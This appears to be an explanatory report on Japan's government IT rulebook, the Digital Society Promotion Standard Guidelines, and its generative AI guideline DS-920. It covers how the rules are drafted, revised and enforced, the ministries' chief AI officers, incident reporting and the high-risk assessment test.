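# Japan's Digital Society Promotion Standard Guidelines and the government's generative AI rules

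## What the Standard Guidelines are and how they are made

DS-920 is the Japanese government's guideline on how ministries buy and use generative AI. Its first version dates from 27 May 2025, and an interministerial board approved the second on 12 June 2026, according to the Digital Agency's *The Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026). DS-920 is part of an older rulebook for government IT, the Digital Society Promotion Standard Guidelines, so the AI rules have the same standing as the rules on cloud services or ministry websites and change by the same procedure.

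The Digital Agency opened on 1 September 2021, when two new laws took effect: the Basic Act on the Formation of a Digital Society and the act that set up the Agency. It oversees the ministries' information systems, runs some systems itself and writes the Standard Guidelines. Article 14 of the second act places a Council for the Promotion of a Digital Society inside the Agency to promote digital policy. The Council has an Executive Board under it, made up of the Agency's chief officer and the Council's secretaries (*kanji*). The Board assesses progress on the government's digital priorities, brings together the ministries' medium- and long-term IT plans, and decides on the rules in the Standard Guidelines. The core guideline of the series, the Digital Agency's *デジタル・ガバメント推進標準ガイドライン* (September 2021 edition), describes this division of work.

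### One series, two names

The first edition of the core guideline dates from 3 December 2014, before the Agency existed. A revision in May 2017 added a procedure for reviewing the text and a check on how ministries were applying it. Another revision on 30 March 2018, after the government had settled on a Digital Government Action Plan, gave the guideline its "Digital Government" name. That revision also made a more lasting change by organizing the guideline and its supporting documents into one system and setting out how the government was to adopt them.

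The next major revision came on 10 September 2021, nine days after the Digital Agency opened. Much of it simply replaced old institutions with new ones. "Digital Agency" replaced "Cabinet Secretariat" and "Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications" in many chapters, the Executive Board took over from a liaison conference of the ministries' chief information officers, and the post of Government CIO disappeared from the text. The Cabinet Secretariat's IT strategy office had closed the month before, according to the Digital Agency's glossary of the series, *標準ガイドライン群用語集* (2025).

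For a time the whole series had "Digital Government" in its name too. The Agency changed this to "Digital Society" because its job was to promote digitalisation throughout society and not only inside government, as it explains at the head of its official list of the documents, *Standard Guidelines for the Promotion of a Digital*. It kept "Digital Government" mainly for documents that define the government's internal procedures. The two names now in use are easy to confuse, because the Digital *Government* Promotion Standard Guideline (DS-100) is a single document in the series called the Digital *Society* Promotion Standard Guidelines. DS-100 is the core rulebook and covers a government system from planning and budgeting to procurement, operation and audit.

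### Normative and Informative

Every document in the series is labelled either Normative or Informative. In the Digital Agency's English wording, a Normative document specifies "the content to be observed as rules" for developing and managing government information systems, while an Informative document is "for reference". The series has no intermediate category, such as "comply or explain" or recommended practice.

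The labels follow a distinction the Digital Agency had already made in the 2021 edition of the core guideline. In that edition, the agency described the core guideline and the annexes that serve the same purpose in specific fields as common rules of the government, and the commentary, practical guidebook and technical reports as reference documents.

A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it is a rule, so ministry officials have to check the Normative or Informative label on its cover. DS-200, on building security into systems from the design stage, and DS-221, on testing for vulnerabilities, are both "guidelines" and are Informative. DS-210, on zero trust (a security approach that checks every access instead of trusting whatever is inside the network), is a "policy" and is also Informative, but DS-310, a "basic policy" on cloud services, is Normative.

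The difference between Normative and Informative documents is clearest in DS-100 and its two companions, which the Digital Agency's *標準ガイドライン群改定のポイント* (2024), slides on that year's revision, treats as a trilogy. DS-100 contains the rules, runs to about 100 pages and is Normative. DS-110 is a commentary of about 300 pages that explains the purpose of each article and gives examples. DS-120 is a practical guidebook of about 400 pages, plus templates, with know-how, warnings and real cases. Both companions are Informative, so about seven-eighths of the trilogy is not binding.

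The 2024 revision added material on "tailoring", which means adjusting procedures and deliverables to the project at hand, to all three documents. The Digital Agency added a paragraph to DS-100 stating that projects differ and that a ministry that applies the guideline uniformly may miss the results it wants, so it is important for the project office to tailor the guideline's content. In DS-110, the Agency explained that laws and the ministry's own rules come first, that the office should take expert advice, and that tailoring continues throughout the project. The commentary's examples include agile development, where a team plans, builds and reviews in short cycles, and a system that does not need all four of the standard testing stages. In DS-120, the Agency added practical reminders to revisit the tailoring when the office works out the details of its project plan or when the budget request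 changes the project. The DS-100 paragraph is a little odd in a rulebook because it tells ministries to adapt the rules they are supposed to observe. Although it has normative status, its wording is soft, since it calls tailoring "important" and does not say that the office must do it.

DS-120 is very different in style. One of the cases the Agency added in 2024 describes an online application system built on a commercial cloud service. The standard features were not enough, so the builders wrote an extra function in JavaScript. That function relied on a component of the cloud service, and when the provider changed the component in an update, the system went down for weeks. The Agency included the case to help other project offices avoid the same mistake, not to set a rule.

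### Nine rules among thirty documents

The Digital Agency's April 2026 list has thirty documents, excluding superseded versions. Nine of them are Normative. Three of those nine were on the Executive Board's agenda again in June 2026, according to the Digital Agency's *23rd Meeting for the Promotion of a Digital Society Executive Meeting* (2026).

| Number | Subject | Latest edition or revision |
|---|---|---|
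| DS-100 | Government IT projects, from planning to audit | June 2026 |
| DS-310 | Use of cloud services | May 2025 |
| DS-511 | Digital identity when verifying applicants | September 2025 |
| DS-670.1 | Usability | June 2026 |
| DS-680.1 | Ministry websites | September 2025 |
| DS-680.2 | Web content | September 2025 |
| DS-900 | Government web domains | May 2025 |
| DS-910 | Systems with national security or other sensitive information | July 2023 |
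| DS-920 | Procurement and use of generative AI | June 2026 |

The share counts only published documents. Under the 2021 edition of DS-100, the Agency numbers everything in the series and lists it on its website, but withholds a document if there is a concrete risk that publishing it would defeat its purpose.

None of the ten security documents is Normative, probably because the government keeps its security rules in a separate set, the common cybersecurity standards for government bodies. The 2021 edition of DS-100 requires the Agency and the government's cybersecurity centre to keep the two sets consistent.

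The first digit of a document's number shows its field. The 100s are general documents, the 200s security, the 300s cloud, the 400s data exchange, the 500s trust and digital identity, and the 600s service design. No listed document is numbered in the 700s or 800s. The 900s are for "other" documents and contain DS-920 and the rules on web domains and on sensitive information. All three are Normative, so the "other" label does not indicate lower status.

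Some fields are divided further. The Digital Agency's *行政手続等におけるトラストとデジタルアイデンティティに関するガイドライン群* (2025) splits the 500s into the 510s for digital identity, the 520s for privacy (still empty in 2025) and the 530s for trust. Under this scheme, the guideline on verifying applicants' identity moved from DS-500 to DS-511 and remained Normative. DS-500 is now an Informative overview of the field, so older references to "DS-500" as a binding rule now point to a non-binding document.

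### How a document becomes a rule

According to the Digital Agency's *セキュリティに関連する標準ガイドラインの策定について* (2023), drafting starts in the Agency, which works out common standards while running its own projects. It gathers the results in a technical review meeting (*gijutsu kentō kaigi*), which also handles later improvements.

Under the 2021 edition of DS-100, the Agency must show each ministry what it is considering and when it plans to act whenever the Board is to adopt or revise the core guideline or an annex. The Agency must also try to leave enough time for coordination, though the provision sets no minimum period or number of rounds. This gives ministries notice and a chance to object before the Board decides. Ministries can also propose improvements to any document in the series on their own initiative.

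This consultation can be thorough. By late August 2025, the drafts of that year's three service design guidelines, on usability, websites and web content, had been through six rounds. The task force in charge told the technical review meeting that the ministries had no further comments (Digital Agency, *サービスデザイン関連ガイドラインの整備状況について*, 2025).

Several of the changes the task force gave as examples are minor. It dropped a reference to a cabinet decision on policy evaluation that website managers did not need, and it updated the name of the cybersecurity office after a reorganisation. A change to the draft on web content was more substantial. The draft had allowed a ministry to take down or delete material if it met one of several criteria, with an exception for cases such as a time limit in law. In the revised draft, a ministry that deletes material "can refer to" one of the criteria. The task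 force explained that it had never meant the criteria as necessary conditions and was only clarifying this. That may be true, but an official reading the earlier draft would have taken them for conditions. After consultation, officials could choose whether to use the criteria, so the ministries had a lighter obligation even though the guideline remained Normative.

The technical review meeting took up the package on 29 August. Under the plan, the Agency would check the texts internally in the first half of September, the Board would decide at the end of September or in early October, and publication would follow in mid-October. The Board made its decision on 30 September, the date on the cover of the Digital Agency's *ウェブコンテンツガイドライン* (2025). The Agency put the accompanying checklists online on 16 October.

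Informative documents can be issued without a decision by the Board. Under the 2021 edition of DS-100, the Board decides on the core guideline and the annexes, but not the reference documents. The cover of the web content guideline records the Board's decision, while the cover of the current DS-500, the Digital Agency's *行政手続等におけるトラストおよびデジタルアイデンティティに関するガイドライン群* (2026), has only the Agency's name. The Agency revised DS-500 in February 2026, five months after the previous edition, to add a newly written manual to its overview. The guidebooks that accompany the 2025 service design guidelines are dated 16 October, two weeks after the Board dealt with the guidelines themselves.

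The shorter route can still include consulting the ministries. The six rounds had centred on the Normative texts, and in August the task force was planning to consult ministries on further documents in the package from September. An Informative document does not need the formal decision, so it can be corrected without returning to the Board each time. Even for Normative texts, this requirement can be light, because the Board does not have to meet. It handled the June 2026 revisions of DS-920, the usability guideline and DS-100 in writing, on a single day.

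### The yearly revision of DS-100

The Agency revises DS-100, DS-110 and DS-120 every fiscal year. It used to publish the revisions in February or March, around the end of the Japanese fiscal year, but since 2024 it has published them in May or June. Most revisions only keep the rulebook in line with decisions the government has made elsewhere.

In April 2022 the Digital Agency rewrote parts of DS-100 to match the new priority plan for a digital society and the government's basic policy on information systems. It also added procedures for budget requests and spending, and split development costs into "investment" and "maintenance". According to the Agency's *主要な改定内容（標準ガイドライン）* (2022), it split the costs because the government had a target of cutting system costs by 30 percent, and officials needed to know which costs the target would cover.

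The May 2024 revision changed even fewer rules. Apart from the paragraph on tailoring, the only change to DS-100 concerned how often ministries follow up and review their medium- and long-term plans. DS-110 had eleven changes that year, several prompted by new editions of outside standards on project management and system audit. In DS-120, the Agency replaced its templates for procurement specifications and requirements. This suggests that most of the yearly work goes into the reference documents.

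A further edition of DS-100 was issued on 27 May 2025, the same date as the first version of DS-920. The Board considered another revision of DS-100 on 12 June 2026, alongside version 2.0 of DS-920. Nine days earlier, at a joint meeting of the Board and a conference of the ministries on digital transformation, the Agency asked ministries to strengthen their IT management offices, which oversee all of a ministry's IT projects, so that they could help project teams from the planning stage onwards. The Digital Agency's request to the meeting, *各府省庁AX/DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* (2026), takes its description of these offices' functions directly from DS-100.

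The government also plans to revise the rest of the Standard Guidelines series so that ministries can make more use of AI when they procure information systems, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' 2026 list of priority digital policies (*重点政策一覧*). The Agency is to work out how ministries should convert requirements and design documents into formats that AI systems can read easily, such as Markdown and JSON, and to test the methods in its own development work before proposing them to other ministries. It also plans to make the Standard Guidelines themselves machine-readable so that they can be fed to generative AI. Work on both starts in fiscal 2026, and the revisions are to follow in stages.

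## Why the generative AI rules were placed in the series

### What ministries had before DS-920

Until May 2025, ministry officials had to look for the government's rules and advice on generative AI in three documents outside the Standard Guidelines: an agreement between the ministries, a guidebook from the Digital Agency, and a notice about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and similar services.

The agreement covered the use of ChatGPT and similar tools at work. Ministries had to report to the AI Strategy Team, an interministerial group, and seek its consent, according to the government's question-and-answer sheet for officials, *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せに関するQ&A* (2024). The sheet's conditions for services that use generative AI included disclosing that use, limiting the first users to groups such as national and municipal officials, logging prompts and outputs, and collecting feedback. If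 a ministry opened a service to the public, it had to make clear that the service was still on trial. These conditions suit a handful of pilot projects that one team can look at individually, but they fit less well once every ministry buys such tools.

The Digital Agency first published its guidebook, *テキスト生成AI利活用におけるリスクへの対策ガイドブック（α版）*, on 29 May 2024. On the cover, the Agency classed it as reference material and said it planned to consider incorporating it into the Standard Guidelines. The Agency explained that it did not yet have enough know-how to write a practical framework or checklist, so it would only point out things to watch for.

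The generative AI guidebook advises officials not to leave replies to public comments entirely to a model, because the procedure exists so that officials read what people send in. But a model can split long comments and sort them into categories for officials to check. The Agency also encouraged officials to try simple prompts themselves before turning to a supplier. In its examples, a model sorts opinions on a proposal to give cats the vote. The generative AI guidebook follows the project stages of DS-120, the practical guidebook in the series, and the Agency asked readers to keep DS-120 at hand. The generative AI guidebook therefore already supplemented the Standard Guidelines before it was formally part of them.

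By the following spring the Agency had three checklists, which came with version 1 of DS-920: one for procurement, one for contracts and one for spotting high-risk projects. In version 2.0 of the guideline, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), the Agency explains that it based the procurement sheet partly on an evaluation guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute and the contract sheet partly on a checklist from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. In June 2025 the Agency added a note to the web page for its *Guidebook for Countering Risks of Using Text-Generating AI (α Version)*, saying that it would merge the guidebook's content into DS-920 and update it there.

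The secretariat of the Executive Board issued the DeepSeek notice of 6 February 2025, which is still in use. The Digital Agency refers to it in version 2.0. If a service keeps its servers in another country, that country's law applies and its authorities may censor or seize data. A ministry therefore has to weigh the risk and ask the National Cybersecurity Office for advice even when it buys nothing, for example when officials want to use a free chatbot.

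DS-920 replaced the ChatGPT agreement. A footnote records the agreement's abolition, under a rule on cloud services that anyone can use by accepting standard terms. Officials may not, in principle, enter confidential information into such services. For other information, the ministry must decide in advance which tasks are suitable, and an authorised official must approve each application.

### From consultation to adoption in two months

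The Digital Agency drafted version 1 jointly with the economy and internal affairs ministries, according to its 2025 document, *The Guideline for Japanese Governments' Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI*. The public consultation ran for two weeks, from 28 March to 11 April 2025, according to two Digital Policy Alert entries, *Digital Agency opened public consultation on draft guidelines for procurement and utilisation* (2025) and *Digital Agency closes consultation on draft guidelines for procurement and utilisation* (2025). The government was in a hurry, and the Cabinet Office's summary of the draft, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン（案）のポイント*, gave May 2025 as the target for putting the rules into operation.

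The Agency's technical review meeting reviewed the draft of 25 April. The Executive Board came later, and the Advisory Board, which now considers revisions of DS-920, first met in September. The review took place online from 9:30 to 10:00 with a single item on the agenda, according to the Digital Agency's *The 24th Technical Review Meeting* (2025). Half an hour is very little for a guideline of almost forty pages and four attachments, so the members had presumably dealt with most of it beforehand.

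By then, the Agency had also decided to place the rules in the series. The cover of the April draft, the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2025), already had the number DS-920, the Normative label and the name of the Executive Board, with a blank space for the date of the Board's decision. The Board approved version 1 in writing on 27 May, sixty days after the consultation opened.

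The guideline's governance arrangements, such as appointing a chief AI officer (CAIO) in each ministry, started in fiscal 2025. The rest of the guideline applied in full only to systems that ministries procured or used from April 2026, the start of fiscal 2026. Until then, ministries were to follow it as far as possible.

### The case for using the series

The Digital Agency says in one sentence that DS-920 is Normative and gives no reason for putting it in the series. The explanation must therefore rely on four features of the series, some described by the Agency and others inferred.

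Coverage is the most obvious reason for placing the rules in the series. The Agency states that DS-920 applies to government information systems with generative AI as a component, except those that handle state secrets or other sensitive information. The role of coverage in the decision is an inference, but an easy one, because ministries already had to observe Normative documents and a new one would apply to all of them at once.

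The Agency also states that it reuses existing definitions, offices and audits. IT terms in DS-920 have the meanings given in the series' glossary. In each ministry, the CAIO takes on the AI part of the existing chief digital officer's work, and one person can hold both posts. Ministries' IT management offices already audit systems under the Standard Guidelines, so the CAIO joins those audits when they concern generative AI. However, eight of the ten terms that DS-920 defines for itself come wholly or partly from the AI Guidelines for Business, which is outside the series. The Agency added the passage on audits only in version 2.0, so the audits can't have been much of a reason for placing the rules in the series in 2025.

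The series needs no act of parliament, though the Agency doesn't give this as a reason for placing them there. The Executive Board could adopt the rules by correspondence. The Agency also needed no new legislation to check ministries' systems, because the 2021 act that created it already provided a basis for that power.

The last feature is quick revision. The Digital Agency explains in *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定案* (2026) that it reviews DS-920 as needed because the technology and its uses are developing rapidly and unforeseen risks may appear. This explains why the rules must change often, but it is again an inference that the Agency put them in the series for this reason.

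The ChatGPT agreement shared three of these features with the Standard Guidelines. It applied across the ministries, needed no act of parliament and was easy to revise, having reached version 2.1 by the time DS-920 replaced it. Only the existing offices, definitions and audits are clear reasons to choose the series over another such agreement.

Habit may explain the placement as much as any of these reasons. The Executive Board had already discussed the use of generative AI at work, its secretariat had issued the DeepSeek notice, and the Agency had written its 2024 guidebook around DS-120. By early 2025, the series was the default place for anyone at the Agency drafting AI rules.

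### A statute or voluntary guidance instead

Japan has an AI statute, the 2025 act on promoting the research, development and use of AI, usually called the AI Promotion Act. Under the act, the government's AI Strategy Headquarters issued a guideline on the proper development and use of AI on 19 December 2025, and the cabinet adopted an AI Basic Plan four days later. Both came about seven months after version 1 of DS-920, so the Agency could take them into account only in version 2.0.

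The December guideline is also more general than DS-920. According to the Digital Agency, it gives the state four tasks: to lead in using AI, to improve AI literacy across society, to examine how AI should be governed, and to be accountable as an administration. These tasks are not detailed enough for an official to write a tender from. DS-920 adds the procedures, including who assesses a project, what goes into the contract and who is told when something goes wrong.

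The government received 377 comments on the draft of the December guideline in a one-week consultation. One of the main points was a call for stricter risk management and greater responsibility where national or local government uses AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *「AI指針（案）」に対する意見募集の結果概要* (2025). A statute on government use of AI could have met that demand in ways DS-920 can't. Parliament could have placed legal duties on local governments and suppliers as well as ministries, and given people affected by an AI system a right to an explanation or a remedy. It would have debated the rules in public and voted on them, and a later government could not have relaxed them by correspondence.

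A 2025 law obliges national bodies to consider the Government Cloud, the state's shared cloud platform, whenever they build a system for their own work. In DS-920, the Digital Agency reminds officials of this duty but only asks them to bear in mind the AI services available on such shared platforms. The government was therefore willing to legislate on its own IT in 2025 but did not do so for generative AI. A statute would have taken longer to pass and amend, which matters when the list of AI products changes every few months.

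Voluntary guidance was the other alternative. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry first published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. The guidelines contain ten common principles, from safety and privacy to fair competition, and separate advice for developers, providers and users of AI. According to slides published by JIPDEC (2025), a Japanese foundation for the digital economy, they rely on companies' own efforts. They are also easy to update. The ministries issued version 1.1 on the day the consultation on DS-920 opened, and version 1.2 a year later.

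The Agency based DS-920 on the AI Guidelines for Business, which on their own would have left each ministry to decide who was responsible for what. DS-920 matches each official role to a role in the business guidelines, so that a CAIO corresponds to a company's executives. It also requires officials who buy or use generative AI to act in line with the ten principles, which are voluntary for companies.

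### How quickly the Agency revised the rules

Version 2.0 is the first real test of whether the series allows quick revision.

| Step | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Board discussions | None | 18 September 2025, 13 January and 10 March 2026 |
| Public consultation | 28 March to 11 April 2025 | 18 March to 8 April 2026 |
| Executive Board approval | 27 May 2025 | 12 June 2026 |
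| First provisions apply | Fiscal 2025 | 30 June and 1 July 2026 |
| Full application | Fiscal 2026 | 1 September 2026 |

Less than four months after version 1 was adopted, the Advisory Board's secretariat presented a list of possible changes, the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた論点候補* (2025). By January it had turned the list into a plan, the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定方針案* (2026). The plan covered a wider range of AI, a new logic for the high-risk test and changes to both check sheets. In March the Advisory Board received the full text with the changes marked.

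According to the minutes of the March meeting (Digital Agency, *第3回 先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード*, 2026), the secretariat withheld two drafts from the public: a reference sheet on intellectual property and notes on terms of use for AI services aimed at citizens. The Agency intended both for use inside government only.

The consultation lasted three weeks, one more than in 2025. The Digital Agency said in its notice, *Opinions will be invited on the draft revision of the Guidelines*, that it aimed to finish the revision that spring. The cover of the Agency's marked-up draft (2026) for the March meeting has a date in May, with the day left open. The Board therefore approved the revision a little late, on 12 June, nine weeks after the consultation closed.

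The new rules then took effect in stages. CAIOs had eighteen days, until 30 June, to settle the measures required of them. The governance provisions began to apply to a wider range of AI systems on 1 July, and the remaining changes took effect on 1 September. By then, Version 1 had applied in full for only five months, since April.

The two approvals were a little over a year apart, which is quick for a binding government rule and probably quicker than amending a statute would have been. The pace is similar to that of DS-100, which is revised yearly. The Board's written decision took hardly any of the time between the approvals, so simplifying that step would have saved little. Almost half of the time was the six months between the first list of issues and the full draft.

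### From text to voice, images and agents

Version 1 covered text-generating AI based on large language models. If a model produced both text and images, the rules applied only to the text. The Agency's 2024 guidebook had the same scope, because officials mostly exchange text and the Agency's own work with other kinds of generative AI was still at the trial stage.

Version 2.0 covers systems that accept text or voice and produce text, images or voice, so the Digital Agency added image and voice risks to the document. An image may resemble an existing work without the official noticing, a synthetic voice may sound like a well-known person, and a speech-recognition error may change the meaning of an official record. If people complain about an unnatural-looking AI image in a public document, the CAIO now has to report the case to the Advisory Board's secretariat.

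The rules apply only in part to systems that take images or video as input, generate video or carry out more advanced tasks, such as AI agents. Ministries must include these systems in their governance arrangements, reports to the Advisory Board and incident procedures, but the Agency sets almost no specific duties for buying or running them. The Agency takes its definition of an AI agent from the AI Guidelines for Business, which describe it as a system that senses its environment and acts with at least limited autonomy to reach a goal.

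The main exception concerns systems in which officials can build their own agents. The official in charge of planning such a system must deal with agents that act without anyone checking their output. The ministry can either restrict these agents or require officials who build them to report them to the system's operator or the CAIO before use. Operators pass any reports they receive on to the CAIO.

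The line between full and partial coverage is odd in places. A system that produces images is fully covered, while one that reads them, for example to process a photographed form, falls into the intermediate group. Many general-purpose chatbots do both. The Agency defines the scope only "in principle", which leaves room for judgement but gives officials no clear answer about which duties apply to an ordinary chatbot that accepts image uploads.

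The treatment of agents also shows the limits of a yearly cycle. In the April 2025 draft, the Agency named agents as a possible extension of the rules. Fourteen months later it brought them under the governance provisions but set no specific duties, citing the state of use in government. Waiting for actual use spares officials from rules about systems they don't have, but detailed rules will tend to arrive after ministries have started using a technology. The passage on agents that officials build for themselves suggests that ministries were already close to using them.

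Annual revision is probably enough for some parts of DS-920, such as roles, contract terms and reporting lines, which do not change with every new model. The scope is more likely to become outdated, because the Agency defines it by a system's inputs and outputs, and each new combination raises the question of whether DS-920 covers it.

The Agency and ministries have faster options between revisions. The Agency can send a notice, as the Board's secretariat did with DeepSeek, and under version 2.0 it also passes warnings about particular AI systems to the CAIOs through their liaison meeting. Each CAIO is supposed to update the ministry's own rules whenever developments in generative AI require it. The Agency and CAIOs can take these steps without a decision by the Executive Board, but can't use them to add duties to DS-920.

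### AI provisions in the usability and web guidelines

The Agency has also put AI provisions into other Normative documents. DS-670.1, the usability guideline, has a section on preventing user errors with AI systems and keeping those systems safe to use. Under version 2.0 of DS-920, officials planning a generative AI system are to consult DS-670.1 before they build or release the system. The Board revised both guidelines on 12 June 2026, so the Agency could refer to the new edition of DS-670.1 from the start.

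DS-680.2, on web content, has a chapter on reliability when a ministry uses generative AI. The Board adopted the edition containing this chapter in September 2025, four months after version 1 of DS-920, and the Agency added a cross-reference to the chapter in version 2.0. Ministries should consult the chapter when they provide information or services on a website.

Keeping the AI rules in the series lets the Agency leave web and usability questions to the guidelines that already cover them, and lets the same Board change several documents together. However, an official planning a chatbot for a ministry website has to read three guidelines, and the Board does not always revise them at the same time.

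## How far the rules bind the ministries

DS-920 is an administrative decision by the Executive Board, without the force of a statute. Ministries are to observe it because it is Normative, but the Digital Agency included no penalty for ignoring it. The rules can still be binding in practice if a ministry that ignores them has to answer to someone who can delay, change or stop its project.

Some of DS-920 is also less binding than its label suggests. In January 2026 the Advisory Board discussed whether DS-920 should refer to a draft government code on AI and intellectual property, and whether the reference should be normative or informative. The secretariat replied that DS-920 was a Normative document with some Informative elements (Digital Agency minutes, *第2回 先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード*, 2026). Version 2.0 has a single label for the whole document, so officials have to tell normative parts from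 informative ones by their wording. For example, appointing a CAIO is required, but sharing useful audit findings with the Advisory Board is only "desirable".

### Consent, supervision and money

Ministries comment on drafts of Normative documents, and their officials help adopt them. Under the Digital Agency's basic policy on information systems, which the Digital Minister approved in December 2021, each ministry's chief digital officer sits on the Executive Board. This officer may also be the CAIO, so the person responsible for following the AI rules may have helped adopt them and would then find them awkward to disregard. But these officials can also agree to relax the rules, and embarrassment does little to deter a breach that nobody outside the ministry notices.

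Unified supervision gives the Digital Agency a way to notice. Article 4 of its establishment act makes it responsible for overseeing the ministries' IT projects, and the 2021 policy has it review each project at three stages:

- Before the budget request, the ministry prepares a project plan and a cost estimate, and the Agency judges whether the project should go ahead.
- When the ministry requests the money, the Agency checks how the plan has developed and has it corrected where necessary.
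- While the ministry spends the money, the Agency can examine individual purchases, and it judges whether the project needs correcting or halting.

DS-920 adds AI to these reviews. The official who is planning a system reports when the ministry intends to introduce it, what the risk analysis found, how the ministry will address the risks, and how it will handle government data. The Digital Agency checks this information and shares it with the Advisory Board.

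It is less clear how strict these reviews are. In the 2021 policy, the Digital Agency said it wanted to be more of an accelerator than a brake, and planned to place its own staff in project teams instead of commenting on written reports. Staff inside a team will probably spot problems earlier, but they may be reluctant to stop a project they are helping to build. DS-920 does not require the Agency to approve a ministry's AI safeguards before launch. A small office that signs up for a chatbot under standard terms may have no IT project for the Agency to review.

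The Digital Agency's strongest means of making ministries comply is its control over budgets. It requests the budget for many ministry systems in a single block, then spends the money itself or distributes it. If a ministry skips the required procedure, or the first review finds no need for the project, the Agency does not request the funds. The procedures for these budgets are in DS-100, so they are Normative too.

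A cabinet order exempts some systems from the joint budget, although the three reviews still apply to them. The grounds for withholding a request are general, and DS-920 does not make funding depend on a risk assessment or a report to the Advisory Board. The Agency could probably use a budget review to challenge a ministry with poor AI safeguards, but it has no duty to refuse the funding.

The Digital Agency's influence also varies with the kind of system. The Agency sorts government systems into those it builds and runs itself, those it builds jointly with a ministry that then runs them, and those a ministry builds and runs alone. Compliance depends most on the ministry in the last group, where the Agency only sends specialists to help with important projects.

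### Internal rules and audits

The duties of ordinary officials who use generative AI come from rules that each ministry's CAIO writes using a Digital Agency template. DS-920 does not address these officials directly, so an official who ignores the CAIO's rules is breaking the ministry's own rules.

The template requires officials to accept that a system's operator may ask to see their prompts and the results. They should keep a record of how they produced AI material, so that the ministry can show it did not copy an existing work. They remain accountable for decisions based on a model's output, and must not use an output if they are unsure whether it is fit for use. Chat records they share within the organisation may become official documents.

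DS-920 has no penalties, but this matters less for some of its rules because they are backed by statute. If an official enters personal information held by the ministry and the supplier uses it for anything other than producing the reply, the ministry may be in breach of the personal information protection act. The Agency also warns that a ministry may face greater liability if it learns that its system is infringing someone's rights and does nothing.

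Otherwise, each ministry largely checks its own compliance, since its IT management office and CAIO handle the audits. The Digital Agency wants audits of AI systems to check, among other things, whether the ministry has carried out the safeguards for high-risk projects. But the CAIO is also responsible for those safeguards, and the findings may never be reported outside the ministry.

At the Advisory Board's March 2026 meeting, parliamentary vice-minister Kawasaki suggested relying less on people to follow every rule. The template tells officials not to enter confidential information in prompts. According to the Digital Agency's minutes, Kawasaki proposed considering systems that would block such prompts from the start. A technical block would probably work better than a penalty, at least for that rule.

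### CAIOs, reports and incidents

Each CAIO has to keep track of their ministry's generative AI from planning to operation, train staff and decide which projects to report to the Advisory Board. The CAIO also has to promote the use of AI, which can conflict with overseeing it, because a CAIO who wants a project to succeed has a reason to rate its risks as low.

The Advisory Board gives the CAIOs an outside opinion. In April 2026, after the public consultation, the board, which then had ten members, considered the draft of version 2.0 in writing, according to the Digital Agency's *The 4th Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* (2026). The Digital Agency runs the board's secretariat with help from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The agency also runs a consultation desk for ministries and a liaison meeting for the CAIOs.

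DS-920 creates three kinds of report to the Advisory Board:

| Subject | When the CAIO reports | What the Advisory Board does |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI systems in the ministry | About once a quarter | Keeps an overview of use across government |
| Projects that may be high-risk | At the planning stage, or later if the risk changes or the ministry discovers that a system contains generative AI | Assesses the project and advises on reducing the risk |
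| AI-specific incidents | When an incident happens and again after the response | Collects the lessons and advises where needed |

Incidents include warning signs as well as actual harm, if the effect could be serious. The Digital Agency's examples include discriminatory output that could cause a major social problem, false information that harms someone who relies on it, and a copyright holder's request to remove AI-generated material. The CAIO and the system's operator lead the response, using a procedure the CAIO must prepare in advance.

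Some incidents are also security breaches, such as when an attacker corrupts a model's training data and makes its output more biased. The ministry then follows its existing security procedure, and the security and AI teams work together. The Advisory Board can recommend ways to prevent a repeat, but DS-920 does not authorize it to order a ministry to shut down a system.

### The high-risk test

The CAIO and the official planning a project use a three-question form to decide whether it may be high-risk. Any one of the answers in the table below gives the result "likely to be high-risk".

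| Question | Answer that indicates high risk |
|---|---|
| What kind of work is it? | Errors could have serious effects, for example on people's rights, safety or property, or on a company's business |
| Who will use the system? | The general public or other unspecified outsiders |
| Does anyone judge the output? | No, the ministry uses it without checking whether it is appropriate |

In the first of the Digital Agency's three examples, an AI error affects the outcome of an administrative procedure and a company has to suspend its business. The type of work alone makes this use potentially high-risk, even if only one ministry uses the system and an official checks every output.

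The second example is a website where registered users search for suitable public services with an AI tool, which summarises the results and directs each person to the right procedure. The Agency rates this as low-risk because the work is not critical, the users are a specific group and someone judges the output.

This rating is generous. The Agency limits "specific" outside users to people who can judge the output from their knowledge of AI risks or of the work, and gives local governments and companies as examples. Registering on a website doesn't show such knowledge, and someone who needs help finding a benefit may not notice that the tool has left one out. The Agency does mention easy access to sources as a condition for judging output, and the tool leads to an official page, so users have some chance of catching a mistake.

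In the third example, a system writes replies to incoming emails and sends them without an official reading them first. The work isn't critical and only one ministry uses the system, but the lack of human review makes the system high-risk. The question about users concerns the officials who operate the system, so it does not cover the risk to the people who receive the emails.

Under version 1, the same email system could have been rated low-risk. The old test allowed a single ministry to use unchecked output for non-critical work, according to the Digital Agency's January 2026 revision plan. The Agency tightened the test because the effects of AI agents were hard to predict. In March the secretariat told the Advisory Board that major commercial services could already connect a model to other applications and reply to emails automatically, so ministries had to decide how much of this to allow.

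Version 1 also had a fourth question, about confidential and personal information. The Agency removed it because the government's cybersecurity standards already require access controls, and the old test could rate a system as high-risk even when those controls were adequate. Advisory Board member Okada worried that the removal would alarm the public. The secretariat did not restore the question but agreed to make the link to the cybersecurity standards clearer in the guideline.

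The change affects a growing number of systems. The Digital Agency reported in March 2026 that 81 of 306 systems for officials' own use handled personal or moderately confidential information by the end of 2025, up from 58 of 295 three months earlier. Access controls can keep such information from the wrong people, but they don't show whether a model's conclusions from it are correct. Ministries now have to use the question about the type of work to identify cases where a wrong conclusion would matter.

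### How much the ministries can decide

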